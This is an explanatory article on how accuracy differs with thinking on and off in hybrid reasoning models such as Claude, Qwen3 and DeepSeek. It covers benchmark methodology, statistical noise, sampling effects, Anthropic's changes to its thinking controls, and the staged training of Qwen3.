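# Accuracy with thinking on and off in hybrid reasoning models

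## What the two modes are and how the gap is measured

A hybrid reasoning model is a large language model that can answer in two modes using the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. With thinking on, the model writes reasoning in a marked block before answering. With thinking off, the block is empty or absent and the model answers immediately. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Two Chinese developers, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek, released hybrid models later that year.

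The gap is a model's score on a benchmark with thinking on minus its score on the same benchmark with thinking off, in percentage points. A model that scores 80% with thinking on and 60% with thinking off has a gap of 20 points. Because both modes run on the same weights, the gap is a fairly direct measure of how much the model's accuracy depends on the reasoning it writes before answering. However, the two scores can also differ for reasons that have little to do with thinking.

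### Why writing out the steps helps

Language models read and write text in tokens, each often a word or part of one. A model produces one token per pass, using roughly the same amount of computation each time and drawing on everything it has written so far. A model that writes a page of algebra before answering therefore gets hundreds of passes and can use its intermediate results, while one that must answer in its first token gets a single pass.

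Models learn to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues point out that the usual reward is binary. It depends only on whether the final answer is right or the code passes all its tests, so it carries no information about the steps. Even so, in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), 170 training steps on a pool of 3,995 problems with checkable answers raised the largest model's score on a mathematics contest from 70.1 to 85.1.

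### What the switch does to the text

The setting that turns thinking on or off changes the text the model has to continue. Software wraps each question in a template whose markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V3.1 gives the full template. With thinking on, the prompt ends with a marker that opens a thinking block, and the model goes on to reason. The only difference with thinking off is that the prompt ends with the marker that closes a thinking block, so the model goes on to answer.

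Qwen3 works in nearly the same way. When thinking is off, its template writes the opening and closing thinking markers with nothing between them, a format included in the model's training data. Users can also turn thinking on or off by typing a short flag in their message.

Researchers sometimes make reasoning models that have no switch skip their thinking too. A baseline in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) opens the thinking block, inserts the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and closes the block. The resulting score is less informative than one from a true hybrid, because nobody trained the model to answer this way.

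Some switches change more than one marker. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one mode without thinking and two with it. The higher thinking mode also adds an instruction at the start of the prompt to reason exhaustively. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the template for a successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which the thinking-on prompt begins with a line stating an effort level between 1 and 100.

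Reasoning effort settings make the model think more or less without a fixed limit. A thinking budget is a limit in tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepts any budget up to its output limit of 128,000 tokens. When Qwen3's thinking reaches its budget, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short, closes the thinking block, and lets the model answer from its reasoning so far. In adaptive thinking, a later variant, the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. "Thinking on" can therefore refer to a range of conditions, and a gap means little unless the reader knows which of them produced the higher score.

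### Thinking off is not the same as answer-only

With thinking off, the model can still write visible steps in its answer, and these serve much the same purpose as steps in the thinking block. Answer-only is a stricter test in which the model may write only the final answer. People often call both conditions "no thinking", which causes a lot of confusion.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran all three conditions on the same questions. One question was to find the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B worked through the problem in the thinking block and then answered 50. With thinking off, it wrote in its answer that w² + (2w)² = 125, found w = 5, and gave 50. In the strictest condition, the researchers began the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an open answer box, so the model had to give the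 value before any working, and it again gave 50.

The condition made no difference on that question, but it made a large difference across whole benchmarks. The table gives mean accuracy for three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Answer forced first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 74.7 | 9.2 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 59.9 | 17.8 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 |

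Part of the loss may come from the odd format, since Lei and colleagues graded the first box and ignored later corrections, and the models sometimes left that box empty or unclosed. But 51 points is far too much to attribute to formatting alone without evidence. Telling a model to give only the answer is a weaker control, because models often write steps anyway. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) also reports that reasoning still appears in answers given with thinking off.

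Developers' tables almost always compare thinking on with a thinking-off mode in which the model can still write out its working in the answer. The gap therefore measures how much the separate thinking block adds to that working. A model with a gap of 5 points may still depend heavily on written steps if its thinking-off answers contain many of them.

### The benchmarks that recur

Eight tests appear again and again in the published comparisons.

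| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| AIME | Solve the 30 questions of a year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest with whole-number answers |
| HMMT | Solve problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, generally harder than AIME |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics |
| LiveCodeBench | Write programs for recent coding-contest problems; a solution must pass every test case |
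| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions, with up to ten options, across many academic subjects |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real issues in existing software projects |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete practical tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal |

In the first six benchmarks, the model reads a question and replies once. In SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it acts over many turns, so the score also depends on the software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. The usual metric is pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, often averaged over several runs.

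### Points, error ratios and log-odds

Suppose thinking raises accuracy on one benchmark from 90% to 95% and on another from 50% to 75%. The second gap is five times the first in percentage points, but thinking halves the error rate in both cases, from 10% to 5% and from 50% to 25%.

A third measure is the log-odds of a right answer with thinking on minus the log-odds with thinking off. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a score p, written as a fraction, has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). Going from 90 to 95 raises the odds from 9 to 19, a log-odds difference of 0.75. Going from 50 to 75 raises them from 1 to 3, a difference of 1.10. The second gain is five times the first in points but only about 1.5 times the first in log-odds.

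The choice can change a conclusion drawn from real scores. Adhinarta and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B twelve times on each question in each mode. The last two rows below use their averages.

| Case | Off | On | Gap in points | Errors left, as a ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, near the top | 90 | 95 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Invented, mid-range | 50 | 75 | 25 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
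| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 26.9 | 75.6 | 48.7 | 0.33 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 0.61 | 2.07 |

By points, or by errors removed, AIME depends on thinking a good deal more than HMMT does. By log-odds the two are almost level.

Points are the easiest measure to understand, since they count the extra questions solved per hundred, but they shrink near full marks. A model that already scores 90 with thinking off cannot show a gap above 10. This ceiling effect can make a gap seem to have closed when both modes are just answering almost every question correctly. The error ratio works near full marks but can mislead near zero, where a rise from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies the right answers by ten but leaves 91 per cent of the errors. Log-odds treat both ends alike, but they are hard to picture, change sharply near the extremes, and have no finite value at 0 or 100. On a 30-question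 test, going from 28 to 29 right answers moves the log-odds by 0.73, about as much as in the first invented example. Points are the sensible default, with one of the other two as a check when scores approach either end.

### How much of a gap could be chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set of similar ones. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For one run on 30 AIME questions with a score of 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, and the 95 per cent interval extends about 18 points either way. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error at the same score is about 2 points.

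The gap between the two scores includes the noise in both. If a model scores 50% on AIME in one run with thinking off and 75% in one run with thinking on, the standard error of the 25-point gap is about 12 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 49 points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME.

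Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different runs, from data noise, which arises because another equally good set of questions would have been easier or harder. Averaging repeated runs reduces only prediction noise. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and two thirds of the variance is prediction noise. For 30 questions, his formula gives a standard error of 9.1 points with one run and 5.8 with ten, and no number of runs brings it below 5.3.

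The *Qwen3 Technical Report* averages 64 samples per AIME question. Under Miller's assumptions, this determines the score on those 30 questions to within about a point, but the error is still above 5 points when the score is used to estimate accuracy on contest mathematics in general.

Comparing the modes question by question reduces the data noise. A problem that is hard with thinking off tends to be hard with thinking on as well, so subtracting the two results for each question cancels much of the shared difficulty. In Miller's notation, the variance of the gap is Var(on) + Var(off) − 2 Cov(on, off), where the last term is the reduction from pairing. If the two modes' results correlate at 0.5, the 12-point standard error above falls to 8.6. According to Wang, a difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must reach about 11 points to be significant without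 pairing, 8 with pairing, and only 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many runs.

Pairing requires the result for every question, but the score tables for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 list only averages. Anyone working from such tables has to use the unpaired formula, which usually overstates the uncertainty.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Isolating the effect of thinking requires comparing the two modes on the same weights. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, makes this comparison in three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B. It leaves out OLMo 3.1, whose thinking and non-thinking versions have separate weights, so a difference between them could also reflect other differences in their training.

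The prompt should also be the same, apart from the switch. The Qwen team used different prompts when it tested Qwen3 on LiveCodeBench. With thinking off, it used the benchmark's official prompt, which tells the model to return only the program. With thinking on, it removed that restriction so that the model could think more freely. The thinking-off score therefore comes from something close to the answer-only condition, and the gap on that benchmark probably overstates what the thinking block contributes.

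Comparing the two modes can be impossible when a model supports different tools in each. According to its model card, DeepSeek-V3.1 supports ordinary tool calls and coding agents with thinking off, and web search through a special format with thinking on. The card therefore lists SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench scores only with thinking off and web-search scores only with thinking on, so readers cannot compute a gap for any of these benchmarks.

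An equal output limit is more likely to cut off the mode that writes more. Graders commonly mark a response wrong if it reaches the limit before giving an answer, as *You Only Think Once* (2026) does in its tests of models that read images. In a 100-question pilot for *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), three small models with thinking on each reached the limit without answering on 48 to 80 questions, so their scores reflect the limit more than their reasoning. The Qwen team set the same generous limits for both modes, 38,912 tokens on AIME and 32,768 elsewhere.

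The number of samples reported with a score can mean two things. It can be the number of single attempts averaged, which makes the score less noisy without raising it. It can also be the number of answers drawn in parallel sampling, which raises the score by voting or selecting among them. A thinking-on score from parallel sampling is therefore not comparable to a thinking-off score from a single attempt.

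Sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters the choice of each token, are harder to equalise. The Qwen team used a slightly different temperature in each mode. They also penalised repeated tokens in all tests with thinking off, but only in two writing tests with thinking on. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists several of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's settings as inactive whenever thinking is on, so an outside tester cannot match them across modes. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that temperature alone could shift a small model's score by up to 15 points, and they advise running each model at its own best value. Doing the same for each mode gives a fair picture of what it can do, but the gap then includes the effect of the settings as well as the thinking.

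## Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors

Anthropic has changed how thinking works in Claude models several times since February 2025, and it has removed the option to turn thinking off from its strongest ones. The scores therefore cover both modes well for some releases but only one mode for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the baseline.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Thinking improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores far more on contest mathematics than on following instructions. R&D World's launch report gives scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, of 90.8% with thinking off and 93.2% with it on. It also gives thinking-on scores of 61.3% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. The thinking-off scores usually quoted for those two tests are 23.3% and 82.2%.

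| Benchmark | Off | On | Gap in points | Errors left, as a ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 61.3 | 38.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| MATH-500 | 82.2 | 96.2 | 14.0 | 0.21 | 1.70 |
| IFEval | 90.8 | 93.2 | 2.4 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

The AIME gap is about 11 questions out of 30. If each score came from a single run, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the thinking-on score must be an average of several runs, because no whole number of right answers out of 30 gives 61.3%.

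The MATH-500 gap is just over a third of the AIME gap in points, but the two are almost equal in log-odds. This suggests that thinking helped about as much on both tests and that MATH-500 scores had less room to rise. Limited room does not explain the IFEval result, where thinking added 2.4 of a possible 9.2 points and the effect is small on all three measures.

Anthropic wrote at launch that it had optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests than for the tasks businesses use them for. Contest mathematics still showed the largest of the three gaps in accuracy between thinking on and off.

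Outside testing gave the same model lower scores. Design for Online's *Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking)*, a directory entry that credits its figures to the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists 94.7% on MATH-500, which is close to Anthropic's figure, and 48.7% on AIME, which is 12.6 points lower than Anthropic's. Subtracting Anthropic's thinking-off AIME score from the outside score would give a gap of about 25 points instead of 38, so both scores need to come from the same tester.

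Comparisons of accuracy with thinking on and off also need to state the thinking budget. In Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), a plot of AIME 2024 scores shows accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of thinking tokens, so each doubling adds about the same number of points, at least until scores near the top. A gap measured at one budget would therefore have been smaller at a smaller budget. Raising an already generous limit changes little, because the model usually stopped before using its whole budget.

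### Scores inflated by parallel sampling

Claude 3.7 Sonnet used parallel sampling as well as thinking to reach two other widely cited scores, 80.0% on AIME 2024 and 84.8% on GPQA Diamond.

For GPQA, Anthropic used the computing power of 256 independent attempts at each question, with up to 64,000 thinking tokens per attempt. A separate scoring model then picked the best attempt without access to the correct answer. The researchers also tried taking the most common answer, but results from that method levelled off while those from the scoring model kept improving. Anthropic did not offer either method in the released model, so customers could not have reproduced the GPQA score of 84.8%. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the release, attributes the AIME score of 80.0% to parallel thinking as well, with the same 64,000-token budget.

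On AIME, using a thinking-on score of 80.0 instead of 61.3 widens the gap between thinking on and off from 38.0 points to 56.7. A third of the larger gap comes from drawing many attempts and choosing among them. For GPQA, RankedAGI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking* lists an ordinary thinking-on score of 78.2%. Using 84.8% instead widens the gap by 6.6 points.

Aggregator sites make the mistake easy because they often list one number per benchmark without saying how the developer obtained it. RankedAGI lists the ordinary GPQA score beside the parallel AIME score. DeepBenchmark's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists the two parallel scores alongside 93.2% on IFEval, an ordinary thinking-on score, and 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic obtained with extended thinking off.

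Mixed lists can also distort the history of the models. Keenable's *Claude's highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months* (2026), an automatically compiled timeline, lists 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79.6% for Claude Opus 4, released three months later. Opus 4 scored 1.4 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet's ordinary score of 78.2%, but the timeline appears to show a fall of 5.2 points.

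### Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), each headline figure is the highest score the company achieved with or without extended thinking. The appendix also lists thinking-off scores for four benchmarks whose headline figures used thinking, including MMMLU (general-knowledge questions in many languages) and MMMU (college-level questions about images).

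Comparing those scores with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking-on scores shows how far a newer model with thinking off could replace an older one with thinking on.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on | Sonnet 4, off | Opus 4, off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 86.1 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| MMMU | 75.0 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.2 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| AIME | 61.3 (2024), 49.5 (2025) | 33.1 | 33.9 |

DeepBenchmark does not state the mode for the 86.1, but its other entries suggest it is a thinking-on score. On the multilingual and visual tests, the new models with thinking off came within 2.4 points of the old model with thinking on, and Opus 4 was ahead on one of them. On AIME, the new models were far behind, whichever year's exam is the right comparison. The two AIME figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by almost 12 points, which is a reason not to compare gaps from different years of the contest.

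Opus 4 scored 79.6% on GPQA with thinking on, 4.7 points higher than with thinking off. With 198 questions and one run in each mode, the standard error of that gap would be about 4.2 points, so the benefit could be close to zero or twice as large. Keenable's timeline lists 83.8% for Sonnet 4, but under the label "Deep thinking + tools". That is 13.8 points above Sonnet 4's thinking-off score of 70.0%, nearly three times the Opus 4 gap, and much of the difference could come from the additional tools and sampling.

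The headline scores for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are from runs without extended thinking. Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.2% on Terminal-Bench, and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported the higher score of the two modes, so any runs it made on these tests with thinking on did no better, though it may not have made any.

With thinking off, parallel sampling raised SWE-bench scores by about seven points. In a separate set of runs, Anthropic drew several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

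The 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a poor baseline for these scores because that model had a third, "planning" tool, which Anthropic dropped for Claude 4. The tool may have given it another place to reason in writing. TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has a similar complication because Anthropic reported scores only with thinking on and also told the models to write down their thoughts as they worked, separately from the usual thinking. Anthropic raised the step limit from 30 to 100 to make room for this.

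### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, test by test

Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers and often tests Claude models with thinking on and off. Its *Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did best on most tests with thinking on at maximum effort. The exception was Terminal-Bench, where it scored 49% with thinking off and 46% with thinking on.

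The result was very different on CritPt, a set of unpublished, research-level physics problems. Opus 4.6 scored about 3% with thinking off and 13% with it on, so it solved about four times as many problems with thinking. The ten-point gain is smaller than the 38 points Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained on AIME, but in log-odds it is about 1.6, nearly the same as on AIME. Even with thinking off, Opus 4.6 scored higher than several leading models that had thinking on.

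Claude Opus 4.7 was released in April 2026. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports its scores at maximum effort, and a third-party directory entry, *Claude Opus 4.7 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)*, reports its scores with thinking off. The thinking-off scores appear to be Artificial Analysis's own, since the model name and the set of tests match.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Off | On | Gap in points | Log-odds difference |
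|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions that a program can check | 43.6 | 58.6 | 15.0 | 0.60 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Resolve customers' problems using a telecom company's tools | 74.0 | 88.6 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-written questions in many subjects | 31.2 | 42.3 | 11.1 | 0.48 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.5 | 91.4 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
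| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete difficult tasks in a computer terminal | 54.5 | 51.5 | −3.0 | −0.12 |

Like Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 scored three points higher on the terminal test with thinking off. Two releases in a row without any visible benefit suggest that thinking adds little on this test, probably because a model working over many turns can reason in the text between its commands and learn from their results. Neither result is strong evidence that thinking does harm, since even on a test of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two unpaired scores near 50% is about three points.

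That cannot hold for every task with many turns, because τ²-Bench Telecom has one of the two largest gaps in points and the largest in log-odds. The IFBench gap is also surprising, given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tiny gap on IFEval. Thinking may help a model follow instructions once they are hard enough to cause mistakes, but this comparison is only weak evidence for that because the models and the tests both differ.

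GPQA Diamond allows a rough comparison over time. The accuracy gap between thinking on and off shrank from 4.7 points for Opus 4 to 2.9 points for Opus 4.7 because of a ceiling effect, as Opus 4.7 had only 11.5 points left to gain with thinking off. Thinking removed a quarter of its errors, compared with about a fifth for Opus 4, and the gap in log-odds rose from 0.27 to 0.32. The smaller gap in points is therefore not evidence that the later model depends less on thinking. Both gaps are also small enough that noise could hide a real change in either direction.

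The two sources for Opus 4.7 also cover a test of reasoning over long documents, on which the model scored 67.0% with thinking off and 78.7% with it on. The second score comes from a revised version of the test, so the 11.7-point difference may be partly due to the revision.

### The gap on a composite index

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single Intelligence Index, which covers more Claude models in both modes than any single benchmark above. However, the company often changes the index's contents, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives Opus 4.5 a score of 60 with thinking off. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5 (Non-reasoning)* estimates its score with thinking off at 24. Subtracting that 24 from the model's earlier score of 70 with thinking on would give a gap of 46 points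 instead of the actual 10.

The gaps below each use one version of the index, with one uncertainty about Opus 4.7.

| Version of the index | Model | Off | On | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 63 | 13 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Spring 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 5.5 |
| 4.1.1 | Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 48 | 11 |
| 4.1.1 | Sonnet 5 | 43 | 55 | 12 |

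The thinking-on score for Opus 4.7 is inferred from that of its successor, Opus 4.8. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4 and reported that this was 4.1 points higher than Opus 4.7, which puts Opus 4.7 at 57.3. The thinking-off score comes from the third-party directory, which does not name the version of the index. The 5.5-point gap between the thinking-on and thinking-off scores is meaningless if they come from different versions.

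The Sonnet scores on version 4.1.1 come from two Artificial Analysis comparisons, *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* and *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. The second marks some of its values as estimates. These scores are the best evidence here on change between releases, because the two models belong to the same line and took the same tests. Both modes improved by about the same amount, 6 points with thinking off and 7 with it on. The gap between the modes went from 11 to 12 points, a change that rounding alone could explain.

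Sonnet 5 with thinking off still scored 5 points below Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on. In 2025, by contrast, Opus 4.5 scored 60 with thinking off, one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored with thinking on. This kind of improvement makes thinking less necessary for reaching a given score, but the gap between thinking on and off does not shrink if the thinking-on score rises just as fast.

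A composite score can also hide large changes in its parts. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), half the weight of version 4.1 of its index comes from three tests of agents, which work over many turns with tools. CritPt has a weight of 6%, so a ten-point gap on it, such as Opus 4.6's, moves the index by only 0.6 points. The gap on the index depends heavily on how many tests of each kind the index contains.

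Artificial Analysis also varied effort between the two modes, testing Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort with thinking on but at high effort with thinking off. Effort affects scores even with thinking off, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 37 at high effort and 35 at low effort. Effort makes a much larger difference with thinking on. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* lists scores for Claude Opus 5 at every effort level.

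| Effort, thinking on | Opus 5 on index version 4.1.1 |
|---|---|
| Low | 52 |
| Medium | 59 |
| High | 61 |
| Extra high | 63 |
| Maximum | 63 |

Raising effort from low to maximum adds 11 points, which equals the gap between thinking on and thinking off for Sonnet 4.6. Most of that gain comes from raising effort from low to medium. If other Claude models follow the same pattern, comparing both modes at high effort would reduce the Sonnet gaps by perhaps two points.

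Newer models also use more thinking to reach their thinking-on scores. Opus 4.6 wrote 58 million tokens to complete the index, twice as many as Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 74 million, about three times as many as Sonnet 4.5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Running the index on Opus 4.7 cost Artificial Analysis (2026) about $1,000 with thinking off and about $4,800 at maximum effort. When the score gap between modes stays the same from one release to the next, the later model may therefore be getting the same benefit from much more thinking.

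### From token budgets to adaptive thinking

Up to the Claude 4.5 models, developers who wanted thinking had to set a token budget. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking with four effort levels, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the 4.6 models still accept budgets, although Anthropic advises against them. From Claude 4.7 onwards, the service rejects any request that sets one.

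Anthropic justifies the change partly as a way to avoid waste. Its *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* says that users previously had to turn thinking on and off themselves, and that leaving it on meant paying for thinking on every question, however simple. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells access to Claude, and its *Adaptive thinking* goes further by stating that the adaptive mode reliably performs better than a fixed budget.

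With adaptive thinking, a thinking-on score combines questions on which the model thought with questions that it treated as simple and answered directly. If a model thinks on 60% of the questions in a benchmark, and thinking raises accuracy on those by 20 points, the gap between its thinking-on and thinking-off scores is 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. A later model that thought on only 40% of the questions, with the same benefit on each, would have a gap of 8 points. The gap would narrow because the model thought less often, even though its accuracy on hard questions depended on thinking as much as before.

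Skipped thinking probably matters little on difficult tests at maximum effort, since the model will seldom classify the questions as simple. It matters more on easy benchmarks and at low effort. Testers can check how often the model thinks by counting the responses that contain a thinking block, and reporting that count would make a published accuracy gap between thinking on and off easier to interpret.

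A tester can also accidentally suppress thinking by requiring a tool call. On models that allow this, the response begins with the call and contains no thinking, even when thinking is on.

### Which models can still turn thinking off

Anthropic gradually restricted the option to turn thinking off during 2026. The table combines information from Anthropic's troubleshooting guide and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Fable is the most capable family Anthropic sells to the public, and Mythos is its counterpart for organisations Anthropic has verified.

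| Model | Thinking by default | Can a developer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Off | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Off | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Off | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | On | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | On | Only at high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | On | Only before the first reply, at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5 | On | No |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | On | No |
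| Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | On | No |

In place of the ordinary off switch, Sonnet 5.5 has a setting in which the model does not think before it responds, but the short updates it writes between tool calls come back as thinking blocks. This is equivalent to thinking off on a benchmark with one question and one reply, but scores on tasks with many tool calls would not be strictly comparable with thinking-off scores for earlier models.

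The change of default can make comparisons misleading when someone reuses an old testing script. A request that leaves out the thinking setting runs without thinking on Opus 4.8 and with it on Opus 5, so the difference between the two scores would combine the improvement in the model with the benefit of thinking. Default effort also varies by model and is medium on Opus 5.5 and high on Fable 5.2.

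Opus 5 is the last Opus model that lets users turn thinking off. With thinking off, it occasionally writes a tool call into its ordinary text, where the call never runs. The faulty text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. Anthropic says this happens most often in work that relies heavily on tools, such as search, and recommends turning thinking back on at a lower effort. A thinking-off score for Opus 5 on agent benchmarks would therefore include some formatting failures, and the gap between its thinking-on and thinking-off scores would overstate how much the model needs to reason before acting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* lists the five effort levels but no thinking-off variant.

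Outside testers have few ways to approximate turning thinking off in models that always think. Researchers can write the start of an open model's reply, as Lei and colleagues did to force the answer to come first, but Fable 5.2 rejects requests that do this. It also rejects requests that require a tool call. Testers can also ask for a direct answer in the prompt. Fable 5.1 usually complied, but in Anthropic's own tests, such instructions did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

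Low effort is the closest remaining setting to thinking off, but Opus 5 still thinks on many questions at low effort. The 11-point gap between its lowest and highest effort levels is therefore probably smaller than the gap would be if thinking could be turned off completely.

Comparisons of the two modes at the top of the Claude range therefore stop in mid-2026. Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, is the most recent model in the index table above. Later evidence will come mainly from the Sonnet and Haiku lines, which may not behave like the larger models. In November 2025 the gap between modes was 13 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 10 for Opus 4.5. If that difference is typical, the average gap will widen once the largest models drop out of the series, even if no individual model depends more on thinking than before.

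## Qwen3 and its successors

Alibaba's Qwen team released eight Qwen3 hybrid models in April 2025, with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion weights, and published scores for each with thinking on and off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which followed in May, also explains how the team trained a single model to work in both modes. The Claude scores cover only a few model sizes and come without an account of the training. The Qwen scores show how the accuracy gap between modes varies with model size within one family, and the report's description of the training helps explain why the gap is as large as it is.

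### Four stages of training

The team trained Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B in four stages, beginning with examples of long reasoning. It collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of test programs, and an earlier reasoning model wrote candidate solutions. The team discarded solutions that reached a wrong answer, repeated themselves, guessed, or drew a conclusion that did not match their reasoning. It also discarded every problem that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model, could solve without working step by step, so the thinking mode started on problems that need reasoning. The team kept the first stage short because it wanted to establish basic patterns of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to the next stage.

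The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems that were new to the model, spread across many subjects, and as hard as possible while still learnable. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Adhinarta and colleagues write the advantage of an attempt with reward rᵢ as (rᵢ − r̄) / std(r), where r̄ and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two attempts out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

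At this point the model had no thinking-off mode. The third stage added one through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For the thinking-on examples, the team had the model solve the first-stage problems again and kept its successful solutions, so that the extra training would not weaken what it had just learned. The thinking-off examples covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other everyday uses.

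The last stage was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, calling tools and writing answers that people prefer. Programs scored the tasks that had clear rules. For other tasks, either a language model compared the answer with a reference, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored it.

The two modes were therefore trained very differently. Qwen3 was trained intensively on hard problems with thinking on, before the thinking-off mode existed, so thinking-off answers could benefit only indirectly, through the shared weights. The accuracy gap between the modes reflects this difference in training as well as the value of thinking itself, so a developer might narrow it by training the thinking-off mode more on hard problems.

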